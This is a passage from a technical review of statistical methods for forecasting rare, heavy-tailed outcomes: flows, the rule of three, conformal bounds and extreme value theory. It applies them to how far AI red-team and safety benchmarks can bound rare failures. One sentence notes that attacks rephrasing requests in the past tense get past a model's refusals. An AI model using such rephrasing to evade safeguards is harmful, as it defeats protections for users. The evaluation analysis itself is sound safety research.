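$$R(z)=\mu\pm\frac{\sigma}{\lambda}\bigl(p^{-\lambda}-1\bigr),$$

with a plus sign for positive $z$ and a minus sign for negative $z$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the tail and can differ between the two sides. With $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=1/3$, which matches three degrees of freedom, the layer sends 2 to 5.4 and 6 to about 2,400. No other layer ever has to handle numbers that large.

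Hickling and Prangle compared flows on synthetic data with different tail weights. The results below are average log scores per dimension for five-dimensional data, and lower scores are better.

| Flow | $\nu=1$ (very heavy) | $\nu=2$ | $\nu=30$ (nearly normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal base | Failed to converge | 2.01 | 1.46 |
| Gaussian mixture base | 403 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Student-t bases, true $\nu$ given | 2.49 | 1.92 | 1.46 |
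| Normal base with tail transform | 2.34 | 1.89 | 1.47 |

The transform also did better than heavy-tailed bases on daily stock returns, though its advantage over separately estimated Student-t bases was small. Hickling and Prangle report major improvements only for very heavy tails, with fewer than about two degrees of freedom. But the log score understates the benefit of a better tail, so a small gain at $\nu=2$ could still mean a large correction to an exceedance probability. One drawback is that the layer always thickens a normal tail. Even with $\lambda$ close to zero, it maps 6 to about 20 and produces a roughly exponential tail, although it still gave good results in Hickling and Prangle's experiments. The layer also changes the middle of the distribution, so the rest of the flow has to compensate.

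### Flow matching

Flow matching is a newer way to train flows, in which a network learns velocities that carry random points from a simple starting distribution to the data distribution. *Mirror Flow Matching with Heavy-Tailed Priors for Generative Modeling on Convex Domains* (2025) finds that when the starting distribution is normal and the data are heavy-tailed, the required velocity can grow faster than exponentially with distance from the centre. Starting from a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution instead limits this growth.

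Flow matching is hard to train from a heavy-tailed starting distribution because it minimises a squared error whose average can be infinite when extremes are common enough. Yang and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random width for each training example and giving it to the network as an input. For any given width, the starting distribution is normal and the average squared error is finite, but averaged over all widths the distribution has a heavy tail. This worked better than a normal starting distribution on synthetic data, images with rare classes and weather maps. The user still has to choose the distribution of the widths, and distributions whose tails decayed at the same rate gave different results.

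*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) changes the data instead. The method replaces each value $x$ with $\log(1+|x|)$, keeping its sign, trains an ordinary flow on the result and then reverses the transformation. A loss of a million dollars becomes 13.8 during training. Pachebat compared the method with tail transforms and a tail-adaptive flow on synthetic data with 10 to 100 dimensions and 10,000 training samples. For the heaviest tails, where the probability of exceeding $y$ falls as $y^{-1.5}$, 2% to 14% of the method's runs ended with a large error, compared with 32% to 58% for the tail transforms. Over all tail weights, its median error in expected shortfall at the 0.99 level was 20% to 27%, compared with 42% to 88% for the other methods.

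Taking the logarithm of light-tailed outcomes compresses them for no benefit, so the method first estimates how heavy each outcome's tail is and takes the logarithm only of those with heavy tails. It still had larger errors on normal outcomes than the tail transforms did. Reversing the logarithm also magnifies errors, since an error of 1 on the log scale multiplies or divides a large outcome by about 2.7.

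The method produces heavy tails, but the Lipschitz theorem still limits it on the log scale, although Pachebat presents it as a way around the theorem. If the learned flow starts from a normal distribution and has a bounded slope, its tail on the log scale is no heavier than a normal distribution's. Reversing the logarithm gives at most a log-normal tail, which is heavy but eventually thinner than any power-law tail in $y$. Hickling and Prangle proved a similar limit for an earlier method, COMET flows, though it often performed well in their experiments. Pachebat's test set of 20,000 samples may not reach far enough into the tail to distinguish a log-normal tail from a power-law one.

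## How much can limited data say about a tail?

Even a forecaster who has chosen the right family of distributions has to estimate its parameters from a finite sample, which may contain no outcomes from the tail. This section covers the errors that result.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose a developer picks 3,000 queries at random from those it expects in deployment, and the model fails on none of them. The usual standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is then zero, as if the developer knew the failure rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on this standard error for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but they are also unreliable on much larger tests when failures are rare.

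A better bound starts from the chance of a clean result. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out every rate that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest remaining rate, $p_u$, satisfies

$$(1-p_u)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three says that if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a deployment of a million queries. Lowering the bound to one expected failure per million queries would take three million tests with no failures, which is more tests than the deployment has queries.

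The rule gives only a bound. A predictive distribution also requires a prior, which is a distribution for the failure rate before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after $n$ clean answers the chance that $m$ more are all clean is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 3,000 clean tests, at least one failure in the next million queries is 99.7% likely. Another forecaster might start with even odds that the model never fails and spread the other half of the probability evenly over all rates. After the same tests, that forecaster would put the chance of a failure at only 0.03%. The test can't settle the disagreement, because a model that fails once in 100,000 queries would pass it 97% of the time.

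In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a developer's mind about whether a model's failure rate is $p$ or half of $p$. If $p$ is 1%, 138 clean tests halve the odds of the higher rate, but if $p$ is one in 10,000, this takes 13,862. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 questions. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520, and a model that fails on one request in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing every one. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

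A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can help more than a larger test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team does not break the model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe response, assuming an unsafe model responds unsafely to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send. The developer also has to measure the 90% rate on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report doing this.

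### Clustered tests

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but many benchmarks contain variations on a small number of templates. If each template has $m$ questions, and results within a template have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 25 questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. With a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 130, and the bound is 2.3%. Kaur warns that this use of $n_{\text{eff}}$ is only approximate, because the formula describes variances, and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

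*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions based on each rule. The average correlation between questions from the same rule was 0.896, which left an effective sample size of about 130. Correcting for this widened the error bar from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, so the benchmark could no longer separate the three leading models. Adding more questions based on the same rules would hardly narrow the error bar. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) adds that if each category of questions has only one source, no analysis of those results can estimate how much sources differ.

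### Dividing the data by conditions

A forecast that depends on conditions needs data for each condition. If a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, split evenly among ten languages, each language has 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to age and gender groups in the same way. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must rise to about 1.75%.

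Splitting the data by several conditions leaves few observations for each combination. Five conditions with ten levels each, such as language, topic, prompt style, prompt length and user type, form 100,000 combinations, or cells. Ten thousand observations leave an average of 0.1 per cell, and if they fall at random, about 90% of the cells are empty. At 95% confidence, a cell with one observation and no failures has an upper bound of 95% on its failure rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% in every cell would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

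Borrowing data from neighbouring conditions, as the regression methods do, helps only if the distribution changes gradually between them. Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness*, state the assumption as

$$\int\bigl|f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x')\bigr|\,dy\le W\,|x-x'|^{\gamma},$$

where $W$ and $\gamma$ limit how fast the density can change as $x$ moves to $x'$. Even with this assumption, many conditions are a serious problem. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the density is equally smooth in $y$, the smallest achievable worst-case error falls as $n^{-1/4}$ with one condition and as $n^{-1/8}$ with five. Halving it takes 16 times as much data with one condition and 256 times as much with five.

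The assumption is also weak in the tail. If the integral is 0.02, an event's probability can still differ by one percentage point between the two conditions. One prompt could have a failure probability of 0.01% and its neighbour 1%, a hundredfold difference. Kaur cites attacks that get past a model's refusal by rephrasing the request in the past tense, so small changes in wording can have large effects.

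### Why density estimation needs smoothness across conditions

Li and colleagues also prove that estimation can fail completely without a limit on how the density changes between conditions. Their theorem has four premises:

- The forecaster has a fixed number of independent observations.
- The conditions vary continuously, so no two observations have exactly the same conditions. The forecaster may know how the conditions are distributed.
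- At each condition, the density is a smooth function of the outcome $y$.
- Nothing limits how much the density changes between one condition and the next.

No matter which estimator the forecaster uses or how large the sample is, some distribution that meets these premises gives an expected error above a fixed positive constant. The error is the integral above, taken between the estimated and true densities and averaged over conditions. For a single outcome, the constant in the theorem is at most 1/36, which corresponds to misplacing about 1.4% of the probability. An error of that size would hardly matter near the median, but in the tail it could be far larger than the failure rate.

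The proof constructs a case in which the data can't reveal the true distribution at each condition. For example, let the outcome be a score between 0 and 1, and divide the range of conditions into billions of tiny intervals. In each interval, a coin toss decides whether the density is $2y$, which makes high scores more likely, or $2-2y$, which makes low ones more likely. With five billion equally likely intervals and 10,000 observations, there is a 99% chance that no two observations share an interval. Since the average of the two densities is 1, the data then look exactly as if every score were equally likely at every condition. A forecaster would put the chance of a score above 0.9 at 10% everywhere, but the true chance is 19% in about half the intervals and 1% in the rest.

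The 10% forecast is still right on average over all conditions, so it is good enough for estimating an overall failure rate. It is not good enough when attackers can find and repeat the queries with the 19% chance.

Choosing a family of distributions is another way to supply the missing assumption. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (Bilodeau, Foster and Roy, 2021) shows that for a family with $p$ parameters, the expected loss in log score can fall roughly as $p/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. This result assumes that the family contains the true density. It also averages the loss over conditions, so the forecast can be poor for a rare kind of query even when the average loss is small.

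### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage without requiring a correct density. Suppose a model forecasts an upper limit $\hat q(x)$ for some outcome. The developer collects $n$ new cases, called calibration points, and computes each error $s_i=y_i-\hat q(x_i)$. For an error rate $a$, the corrected limit is $\hat q(x)$ plus the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-a)$ rounded up. If the next case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ errors. The outcome therefore exceeds the corrected limit with probability at most $a$, even if the original model was bad.

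The method needs $k\le n$, because there is no error larger than the largest. This means

$$(n+1)(1-a)\le n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac1a-1.$$

Conformal prediction needs at least 19 calibration points for an error rate of 5%, 999 for 0.1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that with fewer points the prediction limit is infinite. The paper gets a finite limit by fitting a tail model to the calibration errors, which replaces the missing data with an assumption about the tail.

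Having the minimum number of points guarantees the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 points and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit depends only on the largest error. The distribution that Pasche and colleagues give implies a chance of $(1-r)^{999}$ that the true probability of exceeding the limit is above $r$. That probability has a 37% chance of being above 0.1% and a 5% chance of being above 0.3%. To be 95% confident that it is at most 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 points, as in the rule of three.

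The guarantee also holds only on average across conditions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. A chatbot developer's intervals could fail in the same way for every query in a rare language.

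### Why intervals can't be valid at every condition

Requiring 95% coverage at every condition $x$, an obvious remedy, can make the intervals useless. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, showed that this happens when the method must work for every possible distribution, the sample is finite, and the exact condition $x$ has zero probability of appearing in that sample. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the interval's expected length is then infinite, even when the data follow a simple bell curve.

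To see why, we can pick any value $y$ and imagine a distribution identical to the true one except very close to $x$, where the outcome is always $y$. If that region is small enough, the sample will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method gives practically the same interval under both distributions. The interval must contain $y$ at least 95% of the time under the imagined distribution, so it must do so under the true one too. Since this holds for every $y$, a 95% interval for a benchmark score between 0 and 100 must cover at least 95 of the 100 points on average.

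The result doesn't apply if the same condition occurs repeatedly, as when a developer trains many models with exactly $10^{24}$ operations. *Conformal Prediction* (2020) lists two more exceptions, when the forecaster knows the true distribution or assumes one, as Bayesian methods do. Lei and Wasserman also prove that coverage at each condition can approach the target as the sample grows, if the density is smooth enough.

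Without such assumptions, even a weaker guarantee is hard to meet with narrow intervals. Barber and colleagues studied the requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of cases. A method can meet it by using a much stricter overall error rate, $0.05\,\delta$, and they proved that no method can do substantially better. For groups as small as 1% of cases, that means 99.95% coverage overall, which takes at least 1,999 calibration points and usually gives very wide intervals. The requirement is this strict because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated cases.

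A forecaster can still guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance. Lei and Wasserman divide the conditions into bins and calibrate each bin separately. Each bin then needs its own $1/a-1$ points, so a 5% error rate in all 100,000 cells of the earlier example would take at least 1.9 million points. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) reviews other options, such as guaranteeing coverage near a randomly shifted version of $x$. Its own method limits an average miss rate that gives extra weight to conditions with high miss rates. The method can also blur the conditions so that nearby cases count together. A developer can use these methods to protect known user groups, but none of them guarantees coverage for a group that nobody defined in advance.

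### How parameter uncertainty makes a tail heavier

Uncertainty about parameters can give a forecast a heavy tail even when the outcomes themselves have a light one. Suppose outcomes are normal with unknown mean and variance, and a sample of $n$ has mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s$. A plug-in forecast treats these estimates as the true values. But the difference between the next outcome $Y$ and $\bar y$ has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, since $\bar y$ has an error of its own, and $s$ may be too small. Accounting for both gives

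$$\frac{Y-\bar y}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}\sim t_{n-1},$$

a Student-t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With four observations, that is three degrees of freedom, like the heavy-tailed forecast of weekly failures in the last section.

| Sample size | Chance that the next outcome exceeds $\bar y+4s$ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 92 |
| 10 | 1 in 480 |
| 30 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 100 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Plug-in forecast, any size | 1 in 32,000 |

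The plug-in forecast understates this probability by a factor of about 340 with five observations, and still by a factor of two with 100. The five invented benchmark scores at $10^{24}$ operations have a mean of 41.2 and a sample standard deviation of 10.9. From these, the plug-in forecast gives a 0.02% chance of a score above 80, while the Student-t gives 1.6%. The Student-t also gives a 0.4% chance of an impossible score above 100, but most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from scores between 80 and 100.

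A Bayesian forecaster gets the same Student-t by averaging normal distributions over the plausible means and variances, but only with a particular prior. Sweeting and Jewson (2026) explain in *The predictive discrepancy* that this prior, called the right Haar prior, makes the forecast exactly calibrated in repeated use for models like this one. With another standard choice, Jeffreys' prior, the 1 in 92 would become 1 in 210. For most models, no prior gives exact calibration at every probability level, although the error in coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

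Priors matter more the further a forecast goes beyond the data. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) compared ways of forecasting the severity of ocean storms over periods of up to 100,000 years. Plug-in forecasts were too narrow and underpredicted the largest values. Averaging over parameters worked much better, but the forecasts still tended to overpredict large values with a flat prior and underpredict them with Jeffreys' prior.

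### Single networks and ensembles

A single trained network also gives a plug-in forecast. A mixture density network's widths describe the spread of outcomes for one fitted set of parameters, but leave out uncertainty about those parameters. A forecaster can include part of that uncertainty with an ensemble, by training several networks from different random starting points or on different resamples of the data and averaging their densities.

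For example, suppose five networks forecast a score with normal distributions, all with a standard deviation of 5 and with means of 35, 38, 40, 42 and 45. The middle network gives a 0.13% chance of a score above 55. The ensemble gives 0.58%, over four times as much, and nearly 80% of that comes from the network with the highest mean. An ensemble's tail can therefore depend on whether it includes one network with a high mean.

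Bayesian methods average over all plausible parameters, so they can include unlikely but dangerous possibilities that five networks would miss. For large networks, the exact average takes too much computation, so forecasters approximate it. Neither approach can make up for training data that contain no failures. With such data, all five networks will probably forecast almost no failures, and their agreement won't show that the true rate is low. A Bayesian forecast will depend on the prior, as it did after the 3,000 clean tests.

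### Conditions outside the data

Test results support a bound only for the kinds of query in the test. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but 1% of deployment queries are in a language that the developer never tested. If the model fails on all of those, a million deployment queries will produce 10,000 failures, ten times the maximum implied by the bound. Without further assumptions, any untested share of queries above 0.1% adds more to the worst-case failure rate than the statistical uncertainty does.

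Kaur compared the text of two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Most of those queries were probably ordinary requests, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle this.

A forecaster can extend a fitted curve beyond the data for a condition such as compute, but several curves may fit the data equally well. The fifteen invented scores average 21.6, 31.4 and 41.2 at $10^{22}$, $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ operations. A straight line passes through these averages exactly, and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 60 comes within 0.2 points of each. At $10^{25}$ operations the line predicts 51 and the S-shaped curve predicts 49, but at $10^{27}$ they predict 71 and 57.

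Standard prediction intervals do widen outside the data. For a straight line and a constant outcome spread, the standard error of a forecast at $x$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}}.$$

With the compute levels of the fifteen models, this is 1.08 at $10^{24}$ and 1.63 at $10^{27}$. The extra width accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and height, but not about whether the trend is linear. A forecaster can average over several curves, but their weights beyond the data will come mostly from the prior. Assuming smoothness doesn't help much either, because the limit on how much the density can change grows with distance until it allows any density.

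Under some assumptions, data at one condition can inform forecasts at another. *Engression* (2023) assumes that noise $\eta$ is added to the condition $x$ before the curve $g$ maps it to an outcome, so that $Y=g(x+\eta)$ instead of $Y=g(x)+\eta$. Applied to AI scores, this would mean that a lucky training run behaves like an ordinary run with more compute. The highest scores at $10^{24}$ would then match typical scores somewhat beyond $10^{24}$, and a method that fits the whole distribution could learn that part of the curve. But if luck adds points directly to the score, those high scores are no evidence about larger models. Data from $10^{24}$ and below may not be enough to tell which assumption is correct.

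## Can extreme value theory supply the missing tail?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with outcomes beyond the range of the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. Above a high enough threshold, the tails of most familiar distributions approximately follow one family of distributions with two parameters. A forecaster can estimate these parameters from moderately large outcomes and use them to calculate the probability of much larger ones.

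Extreme value theory needs outcomes measured on a graded scale, such as financial losses or the elicitation probabilities of individual queries. These measurements can show how close the model came to the outcomes that matter. A test that records only passes and failures, and finds no failures in 3,000 queries, provides no data for fitting the tail.

### The theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan

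Let $y^*$ be the highest value that an outcome $Y$ can take, which may be infinite. In the 1970s James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved that under mild conditions there is a positive function $\sigma(u)$ and a number $\xi$ such that

$$\lim_{u\to y^*}P\!\left(\frac{Y-u}{\sigma(u)}>z\;\Big|\;Y>u\right)=(1+\xi z)^{-1/\xi},\qquad z\ge0.$$

In words, if we look only at outcomes above a very high threshold $u$, the amounts by which they exceed it follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). For a fixed high threshold, the approximation is

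$$P(Y-u>z\mid Y>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape parameter $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail thins out. If $\xi=0$, the formula becomes $e^{-z/\sigma}$. If the expression in brackets is negative, the probability is zero.

A power-law tail shows where the formula comes from. If $P(Y>y)=y^{-4}$ for $y\ge 1$, then

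$$P(Y>u+z\mid Y>u)=\frac{(u+z)^{-4}}{u^{-4}}=\left(1+\frac zu\right)^{-4},$$

which is exactly a GPD with $\xi=1/4$ and $\sigma=u/4$. The shape is the same at every threshold, while the scale grows with the threshold. For most other distributions, the GPD is only an approximation that improves as $u$ rises.

| Shape | Kind of tail | Examples | Chance that an outcome above $u$ is also above $u+10\sigma$ |
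|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, e.g. 0.25 | Thins out as a power of $y$ | Student-t | 1 in 150 |
| Zero | Thins out faster than any power | Normal, exponential | 1 in 22,000 |
| Negative, e.g. −0.25 | Ends at a highest possible value, here $u+4\sigma$ | Uniform, beta | 0 |

A Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has shape $1/\nu$. Benchmark accuracy usually has a negative shape because it can't exceed 100%. The zero-shape case includes the log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed by the definition used earlier for flows, although statisticians often call this case light-tailed.

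*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many kinds of data are approximately normal. The extreme value result does not cover every distribution. For example, it excludes the Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of failures, because Poisson probabilities fall too steeply from one whole number to the next.

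Researchers have begun to apply extreme value theory to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the theory to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries. Jones and colleagues assume that the transformed probabilities have a tail with shape parameter zero when they forecast rare harmful outputs.

### From 50 exceedances to a 1-in-100,000 level

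To use the theorem, a forecaster first chooses a threshold $u$ that $k$ of the $n$ observations exceed. The next step is to calculate each excess $z_i=y_i-u$ and find the scale and shape that maximise the likelihood, which means minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\ln\sigma+\left(1+\frac1\xi\right)\ln\left(1+\frac{\xi z_i}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

The chance of exceeding any higher value $y$ is then the share of observations above the threshold times the GPD probability:

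$$P(Y>y)\approx\frac kn\left(1+\frac{\xi(y-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Solving this for $y$ gives the extreme quantile:

$$q_\alpha\approx u+\frac\sigma\xi\left[\left(\frac{k/n}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 observations exceed the threshold, and the fitted scale and shape are 1 and 0.25. The developer wants to find the level that one outcome in 100,000 exceeds. The ratio in the formula is 0.05/0.00001 = 5,000, and $(5{,}000^{0.25}-1)/0.25$ is 29.6, so the level is about 30 above the threshold.

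This answer is very sensitive to the shape. When the shape is above −1/2, maximum-likelihood estimates from a large sample are approximately normal, and the standard error of the estimated shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt k$. Here that is $1.25/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.18.

| Shape | 1-in-100,000 level, above the threshold | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (one standard error lower) | 12 | 1 in 160 million |
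| 0.25 (estimate) | 30 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.43 (one standard error higher) | 87 | 1 in 9,400 |

The table holds the scale at 1, but samples that give too high an estimate of the shape tend to give too low an estimate of the scale, which partly compensates. Accounting for this narrows the range for the level only from 12–87 to about 13–74. A 95% interval for the shape runs from about −0.10 to 0.60, so 50 exceedances are too few to tell whether the outcome has an upper limit.

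A developer might decide to hold a model back if the chance of exceeding the threshold by 30 is above 1 in 10,000. That developer would release the model under the central estimate of the shape parameter, but not if the shape were one standard error higher. A full predictive distribution should average the probability over the plausible shapes, which gives about 1 in 19,000. This is five times the probability from the central estimate, because the higher shapes raise the probability far more than the lower ones reduce it.

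More data reduces the uncertainty slowly. Four times as many observations at the same threshold would give 200 exceedances and halve the standard error. With the scale again held fixed, the range for the level would then be about 18 to 50.

Forecasts closer to the data are more reliable. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, tested a related method on simulated portfolio losses whose true quantiles were known. The method fits a power-law tail to the overall size of ten simulated risk factors and uses a neural network to learn how the factors combine in extreme cases. From 1,000 observations with 100 exceedances, the median estimate of the 0.95 quantile was 2.55, and the true value was 2.48. For the 0.999 quantile, the median estimate was 13.0 and the true value was 11.9, with 95% of the estimates between 9.1 and 18.1.

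Expected shortfall was harder to estimate, because it depends on everything beyond the quantile. At the 0.999 level, the median estimate was 21.9, compared with a true value of 18.7, and the 95% range ran from 12.8 to 37.3. Gupta and Deo trained the network only once, so these ranges leave out part of the uncertainty. The 0.999 quantile is exceeded 1 time in 1,000, which is a hundred times more often than the 1-in-100,000 level in the example above.

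### Choosing the threshold

The GPD may not describe exceedances over a low threshold well, which biases the estimates. Raising the threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer exceedances, which increases the variance of the estimates.

The standard normal distribution shows both effects. Its true 1-in-100,000 level is 4.26. The table uses a GPD with the same mean and variance as the true excesses over each threshold, so the error in the third column is entirely bias. The last column shows how much the forecast changes when the shape parameter is one standard error lower or higher, with 1,000 observations and a fixed scale.

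| Threshold | Exceedances | Forecast without sampling error | Range from error in the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 quantile | 200 | 3.64 | 3.2 to 4.2 |
| 0.95 quantile | 50 | 4.06 | 3.3 to 5.5 |
| 0.99 quantile | 10 | 4.21 | 3.2 to 7.7 |

At the lowest threshold, the forecast is precise but too low. Even with infinite data it would still be 3.64, and the fitted distribution would end at about 4.03, although a normal variable has no upper limit. At the highest threshold, the bias almost disappears, but ten exceedances are too few to estimate the shape well.

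No single rule gives the best threshold for every data set. Forecasters often plot the mean excess over each possible threshold. If a GPD with shape $\xi<1$ holds above some level, the plot is a straight line above that level, with slope $\xi/(1-\xi)$. A forecaster can also refit the GPD at several thresholds and look for a range where the estimated shape stays roughly constant.

The effect of the threshold choice depends on the problem. Gnecco and colleagues found only a modest effect in their simulations. In a preliminary test of Gupta and Deo's method with 20 risk factors, the error in the 0.95 quantile was 1.2% with a threshold at the 80th percentile and 11.8% with one at the 90th, because the higher threshold left the network too few examples.

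Even with a well-chosen threshold, the main assumption is still that the tail has the same form beyond the data as within it. The theorem guarantees this form only in the limit and doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be.

### Extremal random forests

The tail of an AI system's outcomes may depend on conditions such as the language of a query or the number of attempts. Extreme quantile regression lets the threshold, scale and shape all vary with the conditions $x$:

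$$q_\alpha(x)\approx u(x)+\frac{\sigma(x)}{\xi(x)}\left[\left(\frac{1-\alpha_0}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\xi(x)}-1\right].$$

Here $u(x)$ is a moderately high quantile at level $\alpha_0$, often 0.8, which ordinary quantile regression can estimate.

Gnecco and colleagues propose an extremal random forest, which uses the conditions both to set thresholds and to fit the tail. One forest estimates the 0.8 quantile under each observation's conditions, and that quantile is the observation's threshold. The method then fits a GPD to the excesses, using forest weights like those in a quantile regression forest to set how much each excess counts in the likelihood. The trees split the data by differences in quantiles instead of means, so they can detect a condition that affects only the spread.

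In the main simulation, each data set had 2,000 observations and up to 40 conditions. Only one condition mattered, and it doubled the spread of a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. At the 0.8 quantile, all the methods performed similarly. At the 0.9995 quantile, which on average only one of the 2,000 observations exceeds, the ordinary quantile forests had much larger errors than the extremal forest. A GPD that ignored the conditions also did poorly, because it couldn't represent the doubled spread. An additive GPD model did well with few conditions but got worse as the number of irrelevant ones grew.

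Gnecco and colleagues also forecast the weekly wages of American men from age, education, race and ten columns of random numbers. They fitted each method to about 3,250 men and tested it on about 29,000 others. The ordinary forest was accurate at the 0.9 quantile but quickly lost accuracy at higher quantiles. The extremal forest's errors stayed close to what random variation alone would produce.

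The method has trouble estimating how the shape varies, because small changes in the weights can cause large changes in $\xi(x)$. Gnecco and colleagues therefore add a penalty, $\lambda(\xi-\xi_0)^2$, which pulls the local shape towards a common value $\xi_0$. In the wage data, the fitted shape varied only from 0.22 to 0.24, while the scale rose sharply at around 15 to 16 years of education.

The extremal forest's advantage also shrank as the simulated tails became heavier, because the problem became harder for every method. Gnecco and colleagues prove that the estimated scale and shape approach the true values as data accumulate, but the proof assumes that the threshold is known, the excesses follow a GPD exactly, and the shape is positive everywhere. It therefore doesn't cover the bias from a low threshold, or outcomes such as accuracy that have a ceiling.

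### Gradient boosting for the GPD parameters

Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, estimate the scale $\sigma(x)$ and shape $\xi(x)$ by adding up hundreds of small decision trees. Their method starts with one scale and one shape for all the data, then uses half the trees to adjust the scale and half to adjust the shape. Each new tree groups the observations by their conditions and changes the parameter in each group in the direction that improves the likelihood.

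Velthoen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the problem with 40 conditions and 1,000 of a harder problem. In the harder one, two interacting conditions affected the spread, and one of them also affected the shape. Boosting had much smaller average errors than two kinds of ordinary quantile forest at the 0.99, 0.995 and 0.9995 quantiles. At the 0.9995 quantile, a few very large errors pulled the forests' average error above the 75th percentile of their errors. In Gnecco and colleagues' comparisons, boosting and the extremal forest performed similarly, though boosting did slightly better at high quantiles in two of three complex problems.

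Boosting needs more careful tuning than a forest. An early version was unstable because extreme observations can produce very large gradients, so Velthoen and colleagues limit the size of each step. Using too many trees overfits the data. In the harder simulation, trees with a single split gave large errors because they could only add up the effects of separate conditions. There is also no proof that the estimates approach the true values with more data.

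Velthoen and colleagues found another weakness when they applied the model to daily rainfall at seven Dutch weather stations. The results depended on the starting values, and they got better starting values by estimating a single initial shape from all seven stations together. The fitted model had a heavier tail in summer and autumn than in winter and spring, which a model with one constant shape would have missed.

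### Forests with block maxima

Another approach divides the data into blocks and keeps only the largest outcome in each. It suits records that contain nothing else, such as a log of the worst incident each week. For large blocks, the maximum approximately follows a generalized extreme value distribution,

$$P(\text{maximum}\le z)\approx\exp\left[-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right],$$

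which has a location $\mu$, a scale $\sigma$ and the same shape $\xi$ as the GPD for the individual outcomes.

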